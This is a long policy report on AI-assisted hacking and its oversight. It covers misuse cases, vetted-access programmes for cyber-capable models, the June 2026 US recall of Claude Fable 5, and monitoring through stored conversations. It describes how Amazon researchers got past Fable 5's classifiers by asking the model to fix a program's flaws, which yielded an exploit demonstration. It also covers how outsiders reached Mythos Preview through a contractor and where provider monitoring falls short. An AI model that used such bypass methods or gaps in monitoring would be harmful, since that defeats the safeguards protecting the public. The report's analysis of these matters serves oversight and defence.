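Ars Technica quoted security researchers who questioned whether Claude had worked with so little human help. Anthropic's report named no victims and contained none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other companies could have looked for in their own records. MITRE, an American research organisation that catalogues cyberattacks, lists the campaign but describes the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus". None of this shows that Anthropic was wrong, but only Anthropic had the full logs, so readers could not check its figure of 80 to 90 per cent.

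### Later hacking cases

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for misuse related to hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The September 2026 report describes a few of the more serious recent cases and this time includes some technical traces for defenders to use.

A group that Anthropic links to Russian intelligence planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used AI to monitor whether antivirus products detected its malware and to rewrite the malware whenever they did. Members of a criminal network called ShinyHunters used Claude to steal data and demand money for it. In one break-in, they copied a software company's data in bulk within a few hours of entering its network. In another, they went from a single stolen access token to full control of the victim's online systems in about three hours.

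Those times set the deadline for monitoring, which is far shorter than the month the IAEA allows for detecting missing plutonium. An AI company that reviews flagged accounts the next morning may be a day late. Only checks that act during the conversation can reliably prevent theft by hacking, but they rely on the least information about what the user is really doing.

### Misuse that nobody has counted

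These figures cover only misuse that somebody found. If a harmful request gets past the model, the classifiers and the reviewers, the company records it as ordinary use.

We can't tell from the 832 banned accounts how many others Anthropic missed. Hypothetically, if it detected 80 per cent of the accounts that people used for hacking, it missed about 200, but if it detected only 10 per cent, it missed nearly 7,500. A rise in bans from one year to the next could likewise come from more misuse or better detection.

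A company can estimate the share of attackers its monitoring misses by asking testers to pose as attackers and counting how many it catches. This is worth doing, and is like setting off a calibration explosion at a nuclear test site. But the result applies only to attackers who behave like the testers, and the most dangerous attackers may know something the testers do not.

An AI company can also search its records without waiting for an alarm. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity it associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 biological research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. The search could cover only accounts the company had already connected to those institutions.

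In the nine months to August 2026, Anthropic found only one case of misuse of its Fable and Mythos models, which involved copying. The stronger safeguards may have worked, or the company may have missed something. The models were also new, and attackers may have preferred older ones with weaker filters. Outside experts with access to the logs could at least check how thoroughly the company had looked for misuse. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board could have ordered an external review of the August Risk Report but did not.

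## Vetted access to Claude Mythos and OpenAI's cyber models

Requests for help with hacking are hard to police by their wording. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which the code's owner or a thief could send. A penetration tester does much the same work as a criminal, but has permission, under a contract with the company whose systems are being tested. An AI model cannot verify the contract, and anyone can claim to have one, as the spies who misused Claude Code in September 2025 did.

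A classifier that reads only the request therefore has to refuse both users or help both. AI companies have mostly chosen to refuse. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its generally available models block most cyber work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates at all the leading companies. These refusals weaken security, because a flaw that an engineer could not investigate stays open to an attacker who uses another model.

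Anthropic and OpenAI responded by vetting users and loosening the filters for those they approved. A small group of known customers also produces fewer false alarms to review than the general public does.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. In a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

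Anthropic expected other developers to reach this level soon and had no safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. The company had privately warned senior American officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks significantly more likely that year, according to a report cited in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*.

Project Glasswing gave the model to defenders first. Anthropic's 11 launch partners were Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. They could use the model to search their own and open-source code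 for flaws, examine programs without the source code, and stage attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It chose these partners because many people depend on their software, and a single repair to a browser, for example, protects everyone who installs the update.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. A week later Anthropic offered the partners an upgrade to Mythos 5. An American export order soon covered that model as well.

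### What the defenders found and fixed

In the first weeks, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

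The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Security researchers, mostly from outside firms, had checked 1,752 of those and found that 1,587, or about nine in ten, were real, but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had told the software's maintainers about roughly 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had fixed 75.

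The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, counted 97 confirmed repairs among 1,596 flaws of all severities. The low numbers partly reflect timing, because maintainers conventionally get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. Anthropic may also have missed unannounced repairs. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. Companies repairing their own code were faster, using a publicly available Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

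Anthropic held a list of 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to anyone who could fix them. Someone who stole that list could exploit the flaws without access to Mythos.

The pseudonymous blog post *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use* (claudenews, 2026) reports that the partners had verified 129,000 flaws by October, but notes that a verified flaw has not necessarily been repaired. The same month, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough.

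### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

On 5 February 2026, two months before Project Glasswing, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which let users who verified their identity do riskier security work with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Security teams that needed a more permissive model could ask for an invitation. By mid-April the participants included Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Cloudflare and Oracle, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for security work, to the American and British government institutes that test AI.

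In August OpenAI divided approved users into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removed the filters around OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, but the model's training still made it refuse many requests. Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the two models on advanced requests, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of these requests for ordinary users and 2 per cent for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent for Red users. Approval for Blue therefore makes almost no difference to the most dangerous requests, so the vetting for Red matters far more.

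On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates Critical for hacking, the top level on its scale. In OpenAI's tests the model wrote working exploits for 948 known flaws in Linux, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found 81 serious new flaws in Firefox, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI trained it to stay within the scope a researcher sets. This should reduce accidents, but a dishonest user can set a false scope.

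Only some members of the Red tier can use GPT-6 Cyber, and they need a separate approval. Anthropic adopted a similar structure on 6 October, when it merged Project Glasswing with its own programme for verified security professionals. The two companies now offer five tiers between them:

| Tier | Who may apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Daybreak Blue** (OpenAI) | Adults, organisations and governments | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, checking flaws and repairs |
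| **Daybreak Red** (OpenAI) | Businesses | Authorised test attacks and research into new flaws |
| **Defense Access** (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Much the same as Daybreak Blue |
| **Red Team Access** (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks and writing exploits |
| **Specialized Access** (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids and payments between banks |

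### What the companies check and record

Individuals who apply to Anthropic show a passport or other photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Red Team Access requires more evidence. For example, a small testing firm must have been in business for at least a year, employ two testers with recognised certificates, and supply a recent contract, test report or client reference with the sensitive parts removed. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives a target decision time of two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access.

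OpenAI asks applicants about their organisation, the defensive work they plan and the account they will use. Applicants must also provide legal statements about how they will use the models. Since September, individuals have had to protect their accounts with a hardware security key. Paying for the service does not guarantee approval.

Users accept closer monitoring in return for looser filters, an exchange that LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes as the basis of Anthropic's programme. Anthropic generally requires members to let it store their conversations, because its slower monitors can't work without them. But an organisation that already has an exemption from storage for Mythos or Fable models can keep that exemption for internal work. Some customers can therefore use the most capable models with reduced safeguards without leaving stored conversations for Anthropic to review.

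OpenAI's approval of a customer does not include an exemption from storage. A customer that has an exemption must set up an additional safety system before using GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI also compares suspicious activity with outside intelligence about known attackers, partly to find hijacked accounts, according to its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026).

Monitoring the higher tiers is difficult because writing exploits, a warning sign in an ordinary account, is routine work for approved testers. The monitor has to find out whether the target's owner agreed to the test. Anthropic asks in-house testing teams to confirm that somebody with authority approves each test in advance. That confirmation comes from the customer and, like a declaration to the IAEA from a country that inspectors cannot visit, is hard to verify.

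Vetting still deters some misuse, because a testing firm that attacked a stranger's network would risk its accreditation, its clients and a prosecution.

### The contractor's environment

Unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They belonged to a private online group that collects information about unreleased AI models, and they got in through the environment of an Anthropic contractor. Someone employed by a contractor appears to have helped them. They kept using the model until at least 21 April, when Bloomberg reported the breach, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

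The group itself had shown Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access, which suggests that its own monitoring had not flagged the access in those two weeks. The company had found no evidence that the access had spread beyond the contractor's environment or affected its core systems.

The users said they were curious, and nobody has reported that they attacked anyone. But they could have done a lot of harm in two weeks, since criminals using weaker models have taken over a company's online systems in about three hours. Anthropic may have learned of the breach only because the intruders wanted people to know, whereas a foreign intelligence service with the same access would not have told a journalist.

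Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully, but security also depended on the contractor. Every organisation with access adds staff, suppliers and passwords through which an outsider could get in. Suppose each organisation has a 1 per cent chance of letting an outsider in during a year (an invented figure), and that these chances are independent. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. With 200 it is about 87 per cent. Expanding such a programme helps more defenders but also makes a breach more likely, even if every new member is as careful as the old ones.

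The companies have since tightened the conditions. Organisations in Anthropic's two higher tiers must state that they use company-controlled devices, run background checks on staff and replace access keys at least every seven days. Replacing keys that often would have helped against the criminals who used a stolen Claude key for about three weeks, unless they could also steal the replacements. OpenAI accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses that the customer has registered, so a copied key is of little use elsewhere. None of these measures stops an approved employee from helping outsiders on an approved device.

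Both companies also limit what approved firms can pass on to their own customers. A firm in one of Anthropic's tiers needs separate approval to use the model in work for clients, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let clients type their own requests. Since August, security companies have been able to apply to build Mythos 5 into products that return only a repair or an alert. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer because the user cannot steer the model towards an attack. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a similar arrangement, in which only the approved partner has access to the model.

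This arrangement resembles the "black box" enrichment plant in the Saudi agreement, with the advantage that the customer's army cannot seize it. The dual-use problem remains, because a suggested repair also shows where the flaw is. If the product scans widely used open-source code, everyone who has not yet installed the repair is vulnerable to anyone who reads the result.

### Whether defenders should go first

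The main argument for restricting these models is that it gives defenders time. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that attackers have stronger incentives than defenders to adopt AI quickly and face fewer obstacles. Defenders, especially in hospitals and utilities, often lack money and staff. If they get the best models first, they can fix some software flaws before attackers find them.

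The time before other developers have comparable models may be short. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite estimates that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones, which would mean Chinese models match Mythos Preview between July and November 2026. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months. In October it said the reduction in risk was still not sufficient.

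A head start can help even if defenders do not finish, since each repair that users install in time removes one opportunity for attackers. But finding flaws helps defenders only if the flaws are repaired, and hospitals and utilities run their systems all day and cannot stop them for every update. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt therefore warn that faster discovery may even help attackers. In a joint report quoted by CyberScoop, three security organisations described defenders as "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

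In its April 2026 action plan, OpenAI rejected limiting such models to a very small number of approved partners, saying that this "misses the central challenge". It argued that attackers would use whatever tools they could get while thousands of defenders outside the group waited. It proposed admitting many more users and increasing vetting and monitoring as the models became more powerful.

The two policies have since become more alike. Anthropic expanded access from about 50 organisations to some 200 within two months, and it now accepts applications from individuals. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI initially limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers because of how it could be misused. OpenAI's criticism was a strong argument against having a single, exclusive tier, but its own release suggests that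 it also sees a need for an exclusive tier at the top.

Some defenders whom the companies would gladly admit cannot afford the models. Once the free credits ran out, Mythos Preview was to cost $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) it read and $125 for every million it wrote. A scan that reads 100 million tokens and writes 10 million would cost $3,750, or about $195,000 a year if run every week. A bank can afford this more easily than a volunteer who maintains a free program. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that the model costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller ones, and they recommend giving defenders cheaper models as well. Anthropic has responded mainly with subsidies, including $35 million in credits for open-source security that it announced in August.

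Small defenders also have trouble meeting the conditions. An independent researcher may be as skilled as a testing firm but cannot apply for Daybreak Red or Anthropic's two higher tiers. OpenAI planned to reach small hospitals, schools and water companies through the security firms that already serve them, and Anthropic's products that return only repairs have the same purpose. This is reasonable for a hospital, which only needs its software fixed, but it does little for a researcher who looks for new kinds of attack.

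Foreign researchers had even less access for a time. According to a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), only some verified American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 until October. Different countries use the same software, so a flaw that a Korean researcher could not use the model to look for may also be in American power stations. Anthropic now accepts foreign identity cards and British testing accreditations, which solves part of the problem. But it reviews every application for Specialized Access with the American government, and OpenAI's plan for foreign access refers to "trusted democratic allies and partners". Countries outside that group have the same grievance as countries that cannot buy enrichment plants.

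The broadest objection is that private companies now decide which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that selective access also helped both companies make money from models they considered too dangerous to sell openly. Anthropic has a further conflict of interest because it sells its own security scanner. When the existence of Mythos became public in March, shares in several security companies fell by 5 to 11 per cent as investors feared the model would replace them. Some of those companies now need Anthropic's approval to use it.

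Somebody has to make these decisions, and a company that hosts a model can at least see how its customers use it. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the federal government to take the lead because it has secret intelligence about attackers and knows which systems the country most depends on. Government leadership might produce better priorities, but it would do little to reassure foreign researchers. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public agencies might eventually be best placed to run large security projects like Glasswing. Under its October rules, Anthropic can still narrow or withdraw a member's access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

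## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

For nearly three weeks in June 2026, the American government overrode Anthropic's decisions about who could use its best models. It acted on a report that someone had bypassed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and as a result Anthropic switched the model off worldwide. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* as the first known use of American export controls on a particular AI model.

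### One model with two sets of safeguards

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5 was for selected members of Project Glasswing, and Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, was for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifiers for hacking blocked plainly dangerous requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to look for flaws in a program. They also blocked many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A user who got slightly past the classifiers would then reach only harmless material.

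The filter's safety margin also affected honest users. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that a weaker model took over in under 5 per cent of sessions. But most sessions have nothing to do with hacking or biology, so a security engineer would have triggered the filter far more often.

Before the launch, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and several private firms spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still warned at the launch that it was probably impossible to make any model immune to every jailbreak.

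### Nineteen days offline

Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, soon found a narrower way around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

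The government learned of Amazon's report, and at 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, and Anthropic said officials had described the evidence only orally.

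Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone that day. A passport check at sign-up would not have been enough. As Greenberg Traurig points out, many requests come from automated agents or from programs that customers have built the model into. One business account may serve thousands of employees, and the provider may see only the company's access key. An internet address shows at best where a user is, but the order applied by nationality, so an American in Paris could use Fable 5 while a French citizen in New York could not.

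Nationality is also a poor predictor of who will misuse a model. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order literally, a Canadian accountant would have lost access while an American extortionist could have kept it. The rule makes more sense if officials were mainly worried about foreign intelligence services, but those services can hire Americans or steal their accounts, and users in China had already reached Claude through rented American servers.

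Anthropic withdrew its model from every user three days after releasing it, a quick response to a suspected failure of safeguards. No nuclear supplier could withdraw a reactor this way. Users kept the answers they had already received but could get no more.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). These partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and they were only some of the roughly 200 that had been using Mythos models. Their foreign employees could use it too. The version with fewer safeguards returned first because the government was willing to rely on the choice of users before it would rely on the filters. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable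 5 was available again on 1 July.

### The dispute over severity

Anthropic argued that the bypass had given nobody a new ability. It found that several weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest, could write the same exploit demonstration. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's researchers had got into the safety margin but not past it.

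This is strong evidence about the examples in the report. If a foreign spy could get the same result from Kimi, barring the spy from Fable 5 achieved nothing. It is weaker evidence about what else the method might have unlocked. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that more serious jailbreaks were about to follow. That fear was reasonable because the model underneath was Mythos 5, but the same fear applies to every filtered model. Anthropic said that recalling models for narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

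The safety margin made the dispute harder to settle. A company that blocks some harmless requests as a margin will receive reports of people getting past its safeguards to do harmless things. An official who hears only that somebody "bypassed" the safeguards cannot tell whether that person did something harmless or gained access to dangerous abilities.

Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure covers one known technique and does not predict how well the classifier will block the next one. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, though Anthropic did not say how many more. The government had thus got Anthropic to block almost all attempts at something that weaker models would do for anyone, and defenders got a less useful tool.

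To avoid a repeat, Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

1. **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do.
2. **Breadth:** how many different attacking tasks the same technique unlocks.
3. **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and how few attempts an attacker needs to turn it into an attack.
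4. **Discoverability:** how easily other people could find or obtain the technique.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low for capability gain and breadth. It might score high for ease, since asking a model to fix a program takes little skill. Discoverability would have been low while only Amazon, Anthropic and the government knew the details, but would have risen sharply if anyone had published them. The June outline gave no method for combining the four scores and no threshold for government action, which was the issue in dispute.

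The first criterion also measures a jailbreak against what weaker models can do, so the same jailbreak scores lower as those models improve, even though attackers can do just as much damage with it. That is sensible for deciding whether to withdraw one model, because withdrawing it would not take the ability away from attackers, but the score would be a bad measure of whether the public is safe.

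### Keeping conversations for 30 days

Anthropic's case for keeping Fable 5 online rested on both classifiers and a review of stored conversations. It expected some jailbreaks to succeed and planned to catch them through that review. From 9 June it therefore required customers of Mythos-class models to let it keep their requests and the answers for 30 days. Nothing changed for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored, but the rule affected businesses that had negotiated "zero data retention", under which the provider checks each exchange and then discards it.

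Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. If each variation independently had a 1 per cent chance of getting through (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of 300 would work is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The requests have to be kept for monitoring to show that they are one person's repeated attempts rather than 300 unrelated oddities. An attacker who sent only a few requests a month would leave less to find in any 30-day window.

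Many companies disliked the rule. Forrester, which advises businesses on technology, noted that the rule overrode existing contracts and that customers could not opt out. Companies in regulated industries must be able to refuse storage, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. A bank or law firm may have promised its clients that no outside supplier will hold their information. Forrester also objected that Anthropic alone set the filters its customers had to rely on, without real public oversight.

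Anthropic replied that it would not train models on the stored data, and that its staff could not read conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system has flagged possible harm. Each time they do, it is recorded in a log they cannot alter. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless it has flagged the conversation or must keep the data by law.

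Forrester also warned that safety monitoring was now close to "potential government visibility", because the new White House AI policy used a 30-day period too. The coincidence means little, since the White House was asking for early access to models, not to customers' conversations. But a court can demand records that have not been deleted, and Anthropic has promised to tell officials about significant patterns of misuse.

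American law has dealt with a similar worry about bank records. De Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, recalls that the Supreme Court upheld a requirement for banks to keep records in 1974, partly because the government could not see them without legal process. Conversations with an AI model can reveal far more than a list of payments, and in 2018 the court gave stronger protection to revealing digital records in a ruling on mobile phone location data. De Mello Barreto therefore suggests that any compulsory monitoring of AI should look only for signs of catastrophic misuse, delete everything else after a fixed period, and bar the police from using the data for other purposes.

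Anthropic made a concession on storage in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system, designed by Anthropic with more than 100 companies, in which the records stay in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software still searches the records for misuse, but its warnings go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*.

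This works well when the customer is the victim, as when a bank is warned that someone has stolen its access key and has every reason to act. It works badly when the customer is the culprit, or has a manager who would prefer not to know, because the party under inspection then receives the inspector's findings and decides what to do about them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* adds that customers must now find staff to deal with the warnings. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 with no data retention, so for them Anthropic gave up the kind of monitoring it had called necessary in June.

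### The legal basis

Export controls restrict the sale of goods, software and technical knowledge to foreigners. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This is why the order applied even inside Anthropic's own offices.

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed letter", a notice to a single company that it needs a licence for something. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the letter's two grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and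 Russia.

Both grounds were weak. The department had never treated access to a model as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website, it had said that using software on somebody else's server is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control such remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. Mayer Brown accept that the risk from foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but they found no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog adds that a model's future answers do not exist yet, and that the department has said potential access is not a release.

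Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that the order went beyond the 2018 act. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court therefore ruled on whether the order was lawful, and the department can rely on the same legal theory again.

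### A voluntary process and a government-approved preview

Ten days before the recall, President Trump had signed an executive order that set out a gentler approach. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a secret test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and may work with the government to choose those partners. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 May that a draft had called for at least 90 days before public release. According to the final text, nothing in this process authorises compulsory licensing.

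OpenAI was the next company to release a leading model, giving GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers on 26 June at the government's request. According to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, OpenAI supplied names and the government responded to them. The public got the model on 9 July. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users. The company's own tests had placed Sol below its top threshold for hacking.

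OpenAI used the preview partly to learn whether its safeguards got in the way of legitimate work. Approved customers are well suited to that, but they are much less useful for testing whether the safeguards stop criminals, because the government had picked them for being unlikely to misuse the model. OpenAI tested that with human testers and automated attacks, which used more than 700,000 hours of processor time.

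Critics said the administration had created a licensing system while denying it. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former adviser to Trump on AI, complained that it had no consistent rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the recall arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. It also raised the suspicion that the government was punishing Anthropic, which had been quarrelling with the Pentagon over military uses of its models and which the Pentagon had declared a supply-chain risk in March. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that punishment was not the only motive, although OpenAI could negotiate before its launch and Anthropic had to shut down a product already in use.

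Officials could fairly answer that Congress had given them no law designed for the purpose and that they thought the danger was immediate. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set out in law. The James Madison Institute had endorsed an alternative in which companies would voluntarily submit new models for testing a few weeks before release. That might help, but the government took part in testing Fable 5 before release and still recalled it three days after the launch. Testing does not prevent such reversals unless both sides agree beforehand what result would justify one.

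### What became of the framework

The administration showed companies the finished framework on 4 August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. A model under review must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. The government must therefore accept some monitoring of its own inspections, which is sensible because outsiders had reached Mythos Preview through a contractor.

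People at the meeting could not photograph the document, so companies were working partly from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). There is a good case for keeping the hacking test secret, because a developer could otherwise train a model to score just under the threshold. The case for keeping the definitions, the deadlines and the way to challenge a decision secret is much weaker. Smaller developers worried that customers would prefer "government-approved" models from the large companies that had been in the room, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

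At the end of September, Trump announced a voluntary safety pact after meeting the heads of the main AI companies. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reported that the task force would have to reconcile fiercely divided cabinet factions. In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed among the unknowns whether it prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, it would limit who can check those models.

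### Who can check a provider's monitoring

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the main body that checks AI models in the United States. It is part of the Commerce Department, which also imposed the controls. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test models before release since 2024, and several other developers agreed to do so in 2026. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". UK AISI had tried to break the same safeguards before the launch. Both institutes depend on the companies' cooperation.

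Such tests do not show what real users got past the classifiers last month, or whether anybody at the company read the warnings. An outsider would need to examine the stored records to learn that. In June Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and advance copies of its misuse reports. These commitments are useful, but Anthropic still chooses which of its records the government hears about.

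The European Commission has stronger powers. According to The Next Web's August article *The EU can now inspect AI models*, the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the European Union, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. European law also requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. The version of the American framework that companies saw in August had no process for reporting incidents publicly.

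De Mello Barreto points out that a company that must report any misuse it finds has a reason to look less hard. Governments could deal with this by also requiring providers to keep certain records, as American banks must. But that would bring back compulsory storage for the banks and law firms that had just persuaded Anthropic to let them keep the records themselves.

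## GPT-6 Astra, released after crossing OpenAI's highest cyber threshold

Two months after the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, OpenAI delayed its next model, GPT-6 Astra, under its own rules. OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra had reached the highest level of hacking ability defined in those rules. It released the model less than a month later with new safeguards, some of which monitor the model as well as its users.

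### What OpenAI means by Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is an if-then commitment covering severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two thresholds for hacking. A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

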